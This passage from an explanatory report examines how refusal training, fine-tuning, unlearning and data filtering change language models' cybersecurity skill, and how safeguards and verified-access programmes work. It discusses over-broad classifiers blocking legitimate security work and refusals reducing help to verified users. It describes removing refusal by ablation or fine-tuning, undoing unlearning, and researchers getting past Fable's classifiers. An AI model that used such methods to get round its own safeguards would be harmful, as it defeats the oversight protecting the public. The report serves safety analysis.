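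The safety results also depended on the test. After training on school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than before on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the coherence of a model's answers alongside their safety.

That study used no security data, but ElZemity and colleagues also relied on automatic scoring. Their cyber-trained models took longer than the originals to complete the safety tests, which they attribute to detailed answers replacing quick refusals. The longer times are evidence that the models weren't giving single-letter replies, although rambling answers would also take longer.

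Methods that preserve safety during fine-tuning can themselves reduce accuracy. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested one that pulls weight changes back towards the directions in which safety training had moved the weights. For Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics, one version cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy from 68.5% to 67.8%. The safest version cut harmful answers to 2.5% but lowered accuracy to 49.7%. In the smaller of the two Qwen models, both versions improved accuracy as well as safety.

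Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the data are not about security. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports safety losses after fine-tuning on mathematics, sentiment classification, and code, and *SafeCOMM* (2025) examines the same problem in telecommunications models. A drop in safety after cyber fine-tuning therefore does not prove a special link between security skill and refusal.

In a small study, Isaac and Gervais found that training on authorised security tasks raised security scores far more than weakening refusal did, and increased unsafe compliance only slightly.

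### Security-specialised models

Cisco has released a family of open security models called Foundation-Sec. Its developers trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had not yet learned to act as an assistant, on 8 billion tokens of security text, and then taught it to follow instructions. This reverses the order that ElZemity and colleagues used, so the model had no refusal training for the security text to undo.

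The resulting models are better at some security tasks. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports how often models matched known vulnerabilities to the correct CWE class. Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B was right 53.1% of the time, Foundation-Sec Instruct 70.4% and the newer Foundation-Sec Reasoning 75.3%. On a 2,000-question version of CyberMetric, all three scored between 84% and 86%.

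Those CyberMetric scores also cast doubt on the gains that ElZemity and colleagues found. Their team recorded 73.1% for Llama 3.1 8B on the 2,000-question test before fine-tuning, while Yang and colleagues recorded 85.1% for Meta's instruction-tuned version. If both groups tested the same version, about 12 of the 18 points that the model gained after fine-tuning could reflect how ElZemity's team prompted it or read its answers.

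Safety varied much more than skill. Yang and colleagues gave the models 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test that covers malware and other subjects such as fraud and hate speech. The table shows how often each model refused or otherwise responded safely. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's request.

| Model and set-up | Safe responses |
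|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.75% |
| Foundation-Sec Instruct, default system prompt | 95.00% |
| Foundation-Sec Reasoning, no system prompt | 54.25% |
| Foundation-Sec Reasoning, with system prompt | 93.00% |
| Foundation-Sec Reasoning, with system prompt and outside filter | 98.25% |

Foundation-Sec Instruct was better than the general-purpose Llama at matching vulnerabilities to their classes and also responded safely more often. This suggests that security skill and refusal don't necessarily conflict, particularly since the model had no dedicated safety training beyond basic instruction tuning, according to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025).

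But the system prompt probably explains much of the difference. It raised the reasoning model's rate of safe responses by almost 39 points, more than the 32-point gap between Foundation-Sec Instruct and Llama. Without it, the reasoning model did worse than Llama. Yang and colleagues could separate the prompt's effect from the effect of training by testing every model with the same system prompt on both HarmBench and the security benchmarks.

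The HarmBench results also provide little evidence about false refusals. A system prompt that makes a model decline 93% of harmful requests might make it decline many legitimate ones too, which would be a serious problem in a product for security analysts.

### Interference without shared features

Interference concerns how weights move during training, while entanglement concerns how the finished model works. Either can occur without the other.

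Even if refusal and security skill relied on entirely separate features, refusal training could still shift some of the weights that store security knowledge, because training on refusal examples would not penalize those changes. Removing refusal afterwards would not undo that damage.

Suppose a single feature for dangerous code helped a model both refuse malware requests and find flaws. Training on either task might strengthen that feature. The gradients from the two tasks would then align, and refusal training could improve security skill. The two behaviours would still be entangled, since removing the feature from the finished model would damage both. Sun and colleagues' projection would also reduce any resulting gain in security skill, because it removes the overlap between gradients whether they conflict or align.

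Even a large safety tax is therefore not evidence that refusal and security skill are entangled, and neither is the loss of refusal after cyber fine-tuning. To learn what has changed inside a model, researchers have to compare its activations before and after training, and so far they have done this mainly for refusal.

*DataShield* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on harmless data recognizes harm as well as before but is more compliant in general. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that as models were fine-tuned on harmful examples, harmful prompts activated the refusal directions less and less. The paper concludes that general forgetting does not fully explain the loss of safety, and proposes preserving those directions during training.

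No published study appears to have followed security features through refusal training in the same way, or to have measured the cosine between refusal and security gradients. Measuring the cosine in an open model would take fairly little compute, since it requires one gradient from a batch of refusal examples and one from a batch of security tasks. Measuring it separately for exploit writing, code review and repair would show which of these skills refusal training puts at risk.

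## Reducing cyber skill on purpose

Any damage that refusal training does to security skill is a side effect, but some developers also try to reduce that skill deliberately, so that a model is less useful to an attacker who gets past its refusals. Refusal training mostly reduces the share of requests that a model answers, while removing knowledge makes the answers worse, because the model still responds to a request for an exploit but doesn't produce a working one.

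Developers have two main ways to reduce a model's cyber skill on purpose. Data filtering keeps security material out of the training data, but the developer must find that material in an enormous collection before or during an expensive training run. Unlearning takes a model that has already learned the material and trains it further to make it forget. This is much cheaper, but the knowledge may remain in the model and only become harder to reach.

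### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI filtered security material out of part of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model in its apps and through its API in October 2026. It said it would publish the weights by 4 November. Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting flaws as later-stage training grew. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company traced this to security content in the general text used for mid-training (a stage between the first broad training and the final tuning) and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

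It also trained a version without the filtering. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, says that the two versions were otherwise trained the same way. This makes the comparison a much cleaner experiment than most comparisons of security skill.

Moonshot compared them on an internal test built from real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, Node.js and the Exim mail server. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to write an exploit that ran code of its choice in an isolated environment and retrieved a secret string. It had up to three attempts at each task, with no strict limit on time or on the amount of text it could generate.

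The scores below come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The last column is calculated from those scores.

| Model | Tasks solved | Equivalent on a 21-task test |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% | 19 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |

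The filter lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points. The unfiltered version scored 57.2 points higher than K3 and the released version scored 47.7 points higher, so about five-sixths of the improvement remained.

Allowing three attempts may hide part of the effect. If all tasks were equally hard and every attempt were independent, a model that succeeds with probability p on one attempt would solve this share of the tasks:

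share solved = 1 − (1 − p)³

The published scores would then correspond to single-attempt success rates of about 13% for K3, 54% for the unfiltered version and 43% for the released one. On that measure, the filter removed 28% of the improvement. These figures are rough estimates because real tasks differ in difficulty.

The size of the test matters more. All four scores fit a test of 21 tasks, and the only other totals below 200 that fit are multiples of 21. If there were 21 tasks, the released version solved two fewer than the unfiltered one. Even if it solved none that the unfiltered version missed, a paired test would give a p-value of 0.5. With 42 tasks, the lowest possible p-value would be 0.125. Removing exploit training probably does reduce exploit skill, but these scores aren't enough to establish by how much. The rise from K3 is far too large to be noise.

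### Did ordinary coding suffer?

Moonshot says that it retained general coding skills, as Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports. To check this, one would need to compare the loss in security with the loss in coding:

differential reduction = (cyber score without filter − cyber score with filter) − (coding score without filter − coding score with filter)

The first bracket is 9.5 points for Kimi. If the second were also 9.5, the filter would simply have produced a weaker programmer.

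Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports strong coding results. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2%. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, it scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for K3. These figures rule out severe damage to coding skill, but they don't measure the filter's effect, because neither K3 nor a rival model is the unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro also had substantially more late-stage training than K3, which could easily have outweighed a small loss from the filter.

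K3.1 Pro is more likely to have become worse at defensive work than at coding in general. Antipov reports that the excluded material covered finding vulnerabilities as well as attacking systems, and defenders also need to find vulnerabilities. The exploit test doesn't measure whether the model became worse at reviewing code or writing patches.

### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic disclosed a similar attempt in April 2026, but in much less detail. Its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 says the model's cyber capabilities are less advanced than those of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time. It adds that Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" during training, meaning to lower them more than other abilities.

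Anthropic didn't say in the announcement whether it used filtering, unlearning or something else, which security skills it targeted, or how much it reduced them. It also gave no scores for a version trained without the intervention. The word "experimented" leaves open whether the attempt worked.

The only available comparison is with the previous model, Opus 4.6. The Decoder reports scores on SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether a model can resolve real issues in software projects. BrowseComp tests web research.

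| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (coding) | 53.4% | 64.3% |
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 73.8% | 73.1% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 83.7% | 79.3% |

The coding score rose by 10.9 points while the cyber score stayed flat, which is roughly what a successful attempt to reduce cyber skill relative to other skills would produce. The 73.1% cyber score was measured with safeguards off, so external classifiers don't explain why it stayed flat.

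But the table is weak evidence that the intervention caused the pattern. The drop on CyberGym was about 11 of 1,507 tasks, well within chance variation. BrowseComp fell by more, and Anthropic announced no effort to make the model worse at web research, so scores can evidently fall between versions unintentionally. The case for a deliberate effect therefore depends on assuming that the cyber score would otherwise have risen along with coding. That is plausible, since Mythos Preview scored higher than Opus 4.7 on both, with 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro and about 83% on CyberGym. But it is still a guess, because nobody outside Anthropic has seen Opus 4.7 without the intervention.

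The baseline is uncertain too. *Section 3*, an outside summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, gives Opus 4.6 a CyberGym score of 67% rather than 73.8%. Against that lower score, Opus 4.7 improved by six points. Anthropic probably changed how it ran the test between the two reports. If so, 73.8% is the fairer baseline, but the change in set-up moved Opus 4.6's score by ten times the difference between the two models when measured against 73.8%.

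Anthropic's formal risk assessment doesn't settle the matter either. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi points out that the company judged Opus 4.7 not substantially different from Opus 4.6 on its key risk dimensions, but that cyber was not one of them.

A lower score could also mean the model became less willing to attempt the tasks. Opus 4.7 tended to stop early on the ExploitGym tasks it failed, which might have been quiet refusal. If the intervention taught the model to give up on exploit work, it would lower the cyber score without removing any knowledge. Opus 4.8 later scored 78.8% on CyberGym, and some of its gain over Opus 4.7 could come from Anthropic relaxing whatever it had tried on the earlier model.

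### Unlearning and the WMDP questions

Unlearning has a longer public record, though most of it concerns small models. The standard test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Nathaniel Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Epifantsev and colleagues later used its multiple-choice questions in their study of refusal. The questions cover knowledge that is close to hazardous information but not directly dangerous. If unlearning works, a model should score about 25%, the result of guessing among four options.

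The same paper proposed a method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It trains a model on two kinds of text, hazardous text to forget and ordinary text to retain, and minimises this quantity:

L = ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer of the model during training, and h₀ is the activation of the original model on the same text. The vector u is a fixed random direction of length 1, and the number c sets how far to push activations along it. The first term pushes activations on hazardous text towards c·u, from which the later layers can't extract the text's meaning. The second term penalises any change in activations on ordinary text, with weight α.

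RMU lowered the score of Zephyr 7B, a small open model, on the cyber questions from 44.0% to 28.2%, close to the score expected from guessing. The model's average on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

The model also did much worse on MMLU's introductory computer security questions, though its performance on general computer science questions fell far less. The loss in computer security barely changes the MMLU average because so few of the questions cover that subject. A model that went from 70 right answers out of 100 on those questions to 25 would lose only 0.3 points overall.

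The formula helps explain why related knowledge is damaged too. The retain text came from general Wikipedia articles, which contain little about computer security. A textbook explanation of a buffer overflow is much more similar to the hazardous text than to these articles, so the second term does little to protect it. Adding security textbooks to the retain text should reduce the damage, but it would also make the hazardous material harder to remove, since the two share most of their vocabulary and many of their ideas.

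WMDP also measures a narrow part of cyber skill. Answering its multiple-choice questions requires recall, while writing an exploit requires reading unfamiliar code, forming a theory about it and testing that theory repeatedly. A model could score 28% on the questions and still do some of this work, particularly if it can look up what it has forgotten.

### Does the knowledge stay away?

RMU mostly seems to hide knowledge. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues recovered most of the hazardous knowledge from RMU-treated models by fine-tuning them on ten unrelated examples, or by removing certain directions from their activations. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model virology or exploit development, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. This kind of unlearning resembles refusal as the gate hypothesis describes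 it, except that the model gives wrong answers instead of declining to answer.

Newer methods had much the same problem. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning could undo the best unlearning methods they tested.

Filtering the training data from the start holds up much better, at least for biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on such text, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt.

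A third approach tries to confine the knowledge to one part of the model. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia so that what it learned about biology went mainly into a chosen set of weights, which they then deleted. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as after RMU. The method also tolerates some mislabelled documents, which helps in security, where it is often unclear whether a page about debugging counts as hazardous.

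Filtering probably had a less durable effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro than on the *Deep Ignorance* models. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by further training K3, which had already been through its first broad training and could solve a third of the exploit tasks, so the filter could only limit what the later stages added. As Antipov notes, outside developers can train the model on specialised security data once its weights are public. In October it was still unclear how hard it would be to restore the missing skill.

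The biology results may not carry over to cybersecurity. Facts about a pathogen appear in a limited number of specialised documents, and a model that isn't trained on them is unlikely to work them out. Much of what an exploit writer needs, however, is in ordinary code. Moonshot's test also supplied the source code and a hint, which shifted the task from recall towards reasoning.

### Attack skill and general coding skill

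These attempts test whether skill at attacking software is entangled with skill at writing it, which is a separate question from whether refusal is entangled with skill. If attacking and writing software depend on the same knowledge and reasoning, a developer can't remove the first skill without damaging the second.

The evidence points to a large overlap between general ability and cyber skill. Antipov reports Moonshot's assessment that progress in programming, finding bugs and carrying out long sequences of actions improves cyber skill even without specific training in attacks. Anthropic likewise describes Claude Opus 5 as a general-purpose model whose cyber skill likely reflects broader gains, because the company did not train it specifically for cyber tasks.

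Kimi is more informative because it has a comparison version, but the five-sixths of its improvement that remained doesn't directly measure the overlap. Some security material may have got past the filter. Moonshot also kept debugging tasks, which include memory errors that are also vulnerabilities, and an agent that learns to track down a crash has learned part of exploit development. Whether that counts as leaked security training or general coding skill depends partly on how the terms are defined.

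The result with RMU was somewhat different, because Zephyr lost its knowledge of computer security but kept most of its knowledge of computer science. Knowledge about attacks may therefore be easier to separate from general computing knowledge than the ability to carry out attacks is. The comparison is loose, because Zephyr answered multiple-choice questions and Kimi had to produce working exploits.

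Neither kind of entanglement implies the other. After Carleo and colleagues removed refusal from their 14B model, it was good at inserting flaws, so refusal was separable from that skill. Making the model bad at inserting flaws might still have been impossible without also making it bad at Python. Weakening Kimi's refusal would not replace the exploit training that Moonshot left out.

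## What overlap would mean for safeguards against misuse

A developer that releases a capable model has to decide how far to rely on its refusals. That depends partly on whether refusal overlaps with security skill, because an attacker who removes refusal wants to keep the skill. It depends more on whether the attacker can get the model's weights.

### Who gains and who loses

Suppose a model would get half of all security tasks right if it answered every request. After refusal training, it declines 20% of defenders' requests and 95% of attackers' requests. If the training did not affect its skill, a defender gets 40 correct answers per 100 requests and an attacker gets 2.5.

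The attacker then removes refusal, so the model answers every request. The table shows four possible outcomes, using invented numbers. The last two columns give the number of correct answers per 100 requests.

| Relation between refusal and skill | Answer quality, stock → edited | Defender with stock model | Attacker with edited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable | 50% → 50% | 40 | 50 |
| Entangled, but training cost no skill | 50% → 30% | 40 | 30 |
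| Entangled, and training cost some skill | 40% → 30% | 32 | 30 |
| Not entangled, but training did lasting damage | 40% → 40% | 32 | 40 |

If refusal is separable from skill, defenders lose only the model's help with tasks it refuses, and an attacker who can edit the weights can recover all of that help. Defenders can edit the model too, so the people who lose most are those who use it as released, including defenders whose employers forbid altered models.

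If a model's refusal features overlap with its cybersecurity skill, an attacker who removes those features can also weaken the skill. This is good for safety as long as refusal training has not also weakened the unedited model, and one effect can occur without the other. The overlap could also help the attacker, if removing the refusal features improved the model's answers.

Lasting damage weakens the model for everyone. It would protect against misuse much as unlearning does, and an attacker might reverse it with further training. Most of the paired comparisons on security tasks look like the separable case, but they can't rule out lasting damage.

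### Public weights and served models

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, sort safeguards by how much control the developer needs over the model's use. The researchers work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They distinguish four approaches:

- limiting what the model can do, for example by filtering its training data
- training it to refuse
- monitoring or filtering its inputs and outputs
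- deciding who may use it

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can use all four safeguards. Once the weights are public, only the first two still apply, and users can undo both by changing the weights.

Separability therefore helps a developer who keeps a model's weights private. The developer can teach the model to refuse without weakening its skill, and can offer vetted customers a version that refuses less, as OpenAI does with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Separability is a problem for a developer who releases the weights, because anyone can then make such a version.

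Outsiders can sometimes modify served models too. A thief who stole a served model's weights could edit them like those of a public model. Some developers also let customers fine-tune served models, which is how Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned. In that case, the developer can still inspect the training data and close the account.

Users can also remove a model's refusals by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues describe a well-meaning user who fine-tunes an open model on harmless data and weakens its refusals without noticing. If that user then publishes the model or offers it as a service, other people can misuse it without modifying it themselves.

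### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues measure what refusal hides with a quantity they call effective dangerous capability:

effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

The safety gap is the difference in compliance × accuracy between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards. This product resembles coverage × answer quality, except that its two factors come from different questions. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers. The researchers wrote 1,111 of these requests with the help of another model, 516 about cyberattacks and the rest about biological and chemical weapons. Accuracy comes from the multiple-choice WMDP questions. The researchers counted the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's choice, so a refusal could not lower the score.

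The tests covered Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. Accuracy on biology rose from about 55% in the smallest Llama to about 85% in the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, while those with their safeguards removed complied with up to 95%.

If those two compliance rates applied at every size, the gap would be 0.55 × (0.95 − 0.05), or about 0.50, for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest. These figures understate the growth, because guessing alone gets 25% of the questions right. After a standard correction for guessing, accuracy is about 40% for the smallest model and 80% for the largest. The gap then doubles from 0.36 to 0.72.

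Tests of the unmodified models would have missed nearly all of this. Their effective dangerous capability stayed below 0.05 at almost every size. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception because it complied more often. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that testing an open model only with its safeguards intact gives a misleading picture of the risk. In July 2025 they found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI ran such tests on gpt-oss shortly afterwards.

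The researchers report similar patterns for the cyber questions and for Qwen. But the cyber questions mostly test recall, and Epifantsev and colleagues found that multiple-choice questions barely activate the refusal direction. Unchanged accuracy is therefore weak evidence that refusal can be separated from the skill of analysing code. Carleo and colleagues' test of inserting flaws is closer to real security work, and in that test too the gap appeared only in the larger models.

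Models whose safeguards were removed by fine-tuning gave worse answers to harmless trivia questions, which another model typically rated 10 to 30 percentage points lower. Refusal-ablated models answered nearly as well as before, so the loss seems to come from the fine-tuning and not from the absence of refusal. Trivia is an easy test, though, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found that ablation lowered scores on hard reasoning problems.

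Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate will be too high if models are less accurate on dangerous requests than on the harmless WMDP questions. The safety gap also compares a model only with itself, so a new open model could have a large gap and still add little danger if people can already download an equally capable one.

### Tamper-resistant training

Ordinary refusal training penalises harmful answers from the model as it stands. It does nothing to stop a small change in the weights from bringing them back. Tamper-resistant training tries to make that change expensive. In one approach, the developer repeatedly simulates tampering during training, checks how much harmful skill comes back, and adjusts the original weights so that less of it does. In simplified form, the quantity to minimise is:

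loss on skills to keep + λ × harmful skill recovered after simulated tampering

A larger λ puts more weight on resistance. Another approach scrambles the model's internal representations of harmful text, leaving less to recover. If either approach worked, attackers who edited the model would end up with a less skilled model or spend more time on the edit, even if refusal and skill did not naturally overlap.

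The safeguards against tampering that Tamirisa and colleagues and Rosati and colleagues proposed in 2024 have not held up well so far. Dombrowski and colleagues call them "relatively brittle" and cite a 2024 study by Qi and colleagues, which found that small variations in how someone retrains a model could defeat protections that had looked strong in the original tests. A developer can train only against the kinds of tampering it thought of, and an attacker can keep trying others in private after the model is released. Dombrowski and colleagues did not test any tamper-resistant models, so their figures don't show how much such training would narrow the safety gap.

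Filtering the training data from the start has held up better, at least for biology. A protection that attackers can eventually break may still be worth having if breaking it takes more effort than the model is worth to them. But if restoring one model takes a month and an equally good one needs no work, the protection mostly changes which model they download. It may also inconvenience legitimate users, because weights that resist harmful retraining could resist harmless customisation too.

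### Classifiers around Claude Fable

The alternative is to put safeguards outside the model. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos have the same weights, and Fable's classifiers send risky cyber requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Any overlap between refusal and skill matters much less for this kind of safeguard, because rerouting a request doesn't change the weights. However, if refusal training has done lasting damage to the model's cybersecurity skill, both versions are affected.

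According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers should still block a harmful one that looks slightly less suspicious than usual. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

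Because attacks are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks can be legitimate. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 security requests are harmful, and a classifier blocks 99% of the harmful ones and 10% of the others. It would block 99 harmful requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, so about 99% of its blocks would be mistakes.

In its July 2026 rules, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories. Fable's classifiers should block prohibited uses such as ransomware and high-risk work such as exploit development. They allow many low-risk requests, such as scanning public systems, but block a large fraction. They should allow benign work such as secure coding, log analysis and incident response.

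Anthropic wants to block Fable from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but to allow it to find the rest. What gets blocked therefore has to change as other models improve. This rule is also hard for a classifier to apply, because nobody knows how difficult a vulnerability is to find until someone has found it.

### The complaints of June 2026

Security professionals objected to Fable 5's blocks almost as soon as it appeared. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told the trade publication CSO that in initial tests Fable had automatically sent routine incident response, detection and basic forensic tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's July rules class incident response as benign, so blocking it was an error by the company's own standard. Anthropic acknowledged that many users had called the safeguards too broad.

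At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, which is compatible with Lee's experience. If 3% of all sessions involved security work and the classifiers interrupted every one of them and no others, the average would still be only 3%. Judging how badly the blocks affected defenders would require the rate among security sessions alone.

Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, replied in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that the early caution was deliberate, and accepted that Fable would route some legitimate security work elsewhere. Anthropic made its fullest case for this approach when discussing a different classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* argues that starting with a very broad filter let people use the model while research continued, and that waiting for a better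 filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

That is a reasonable argument for the great majority of users, who got a better model sooner. The cyber filter mainly disadvantaged security workers, though they still received answers from Opus 4.8. The argument justifies only a temporary margin, so it depends on the number of false blocks falling.

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and obtained several software vulnerabilities and a demonstration of how to exploit one. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

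Anthropic later found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. One of them was Opus 4.8, the model that answers requests blocked on Fable. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Defenders therefore get less help from the model, while the blocked work is something attackers could already do with other models.

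About 100 security leaders signed an open letter objecting that the government's order had "taken the best models away from defenders" (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). The letter concerned a complete withdrawal, but part of its reasoning also applies to broad classifiers. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives an example of what defenders stood to lose. Firefox's developers had used an earlier Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities, which they then fixed.

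The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Fewer blocks

Two later releases reduced the blocks. Some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1 in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that customers had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) still described the safeguards on its general models as blocking "most cyber work".

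Fable 5.2 followed in November. Pogorelec reports that in early testing it had about 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1 and about 55% fewer blocks of all kinds. If the September and November reductions in cyber blocks applied to the same sessions, 100 cyber blocks under Fable 5 would have fallen to 40 under Fable 5.1 and 16 under Fable 5.2. But the September figure covered only some users, so the overall fall may be smaller.

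Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as before. The fall in blocks doesn't confirm this, because it could result from either a more accurate classifier or the company accepting more risk. Distinguishing between the two would require knowing what share of legitimate requests each version blocks and what share of harmful requests each lets through.

### Verified access

Classifiers have to infer a user's intentions from text. Verified-access programmes collect evidence that a prompt can't provide, such as who the user is and whether the owner of a system has agreed to a test.

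Anthropic combined two earlier programmes into a three-tier one in October 2026. The table summarises the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who may apply | Limit on users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
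| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

All three tiers include Mythos. Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company's own red team, which tests the company's systems by attacking them, must confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. It must also show evidence of skill, such as professional certifications or published research. Anthropic reviews applications for the Specialized tier together with the US government.

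Approval covers only an organisation's own systems, and work for clients needs a separate application. No tier permits denial-of-service attacks, extortion or the mass destruction of data. Anthropic generally keeps members' data to look for misuse, with some exceptions for organisations, and it can withdraw access at any time.

Verified users may still encounter both classifier blocks and refusals by the model itself. Anthropic can adjust its classifiers for each tier, but refusals trained into the model's weights are harder to switch off for one customer. Refusal training can therefore reduce coverage even for people whose identity and authority Anthropic has already checked.

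The benefits for defenders may be large. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that members of Project Glasswing, the earlier programme for organisations that protect critical software, found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The figure comes from Anthropic and doesn't show how many of these flaws the same teams would have found with a generally available model.

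OpenAI started its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It soon added more tiers for people willing to prove that they work in defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individual members must pass a government ID check and other "know your customer" checks like those banks use. Since 1 September 2026 they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential stored in a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members without one return to standard access.

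The passkey rule guards against the theft of verified accounts, an obvious weakness of controlling access by identity. OpenAI says in its application form for organisations that the programme's measures won't prevent all misuse, but it expects them, together with its other safeguards, to reduce the risk enough that it can offer riskier capabilities to more defenders. Applicants must be willing to give OpenAI further information before and after it grants access.

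OpenAI also offers verified users GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained differently, because lifting the safeguards outside GPT-5.6 Sol left nearly all of that model's refusals in place. Anthropic mainly changes the classifiers around a single model. This approach is simpler, but it works only if the model's own refusals are rare enough for security professionals to tolerate.

A third way to control access is to limit what users can ask for. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Mythos would power Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities. Business customers can use Mythos 5.2 this way without joining the verification programme. Anthropic also lets approved partners build defensive products on its models, as long as customers can't direct the model or see its raw output.

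### Refusal, identity or layers?

Refusal built into a model has the advantage of staying with the weights, so it works on a laptop with no internet connection and needs no identity check. It also stops people who would misuse a model on impulse but lack the skill or patience to alter it, and it still applies when someone steals a verified account. Its weakness is that it relies on the conversation to establish legitimacy, so the model can refuse people who have full permission, like the students in Campbell and colleagues' study.

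Supporters of identity-based access argue that permission separates a penetration test from a crime, so a safeguard should check for permission. This check allows a model to give defenders complete answers instead of vague ones. The main objection is that identity-based access gives AI companies power over who can defend themselves well. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Independent researchers can now join the Defense tier, but they can't apply for the tier that permits exploit development, however skilled they are.

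Governments can also use control over access in ways that the developer did not intend. Peter Swire, a former White House adviser, told Stokel-Walker that the June order used export controls but was meant to block everyone, including Americans. He compared it with the US restrictions on exporting encryption in the 1990s, many of which the government later loosened. He also argued that denying allies the best defensive tools could harm American security, because the United States depends on its allies' infrastructure.

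Anthropic combines refusal training, classifiers, access controls and later analysis of usage, on the assumption that each will sometimes fail. It calls this approach defence in depth. If three layers each missed 10% of attacks independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, would get past all of them. But if each layer also wrongly stopped 5% of legitimate requests, again independently, together they would stop 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

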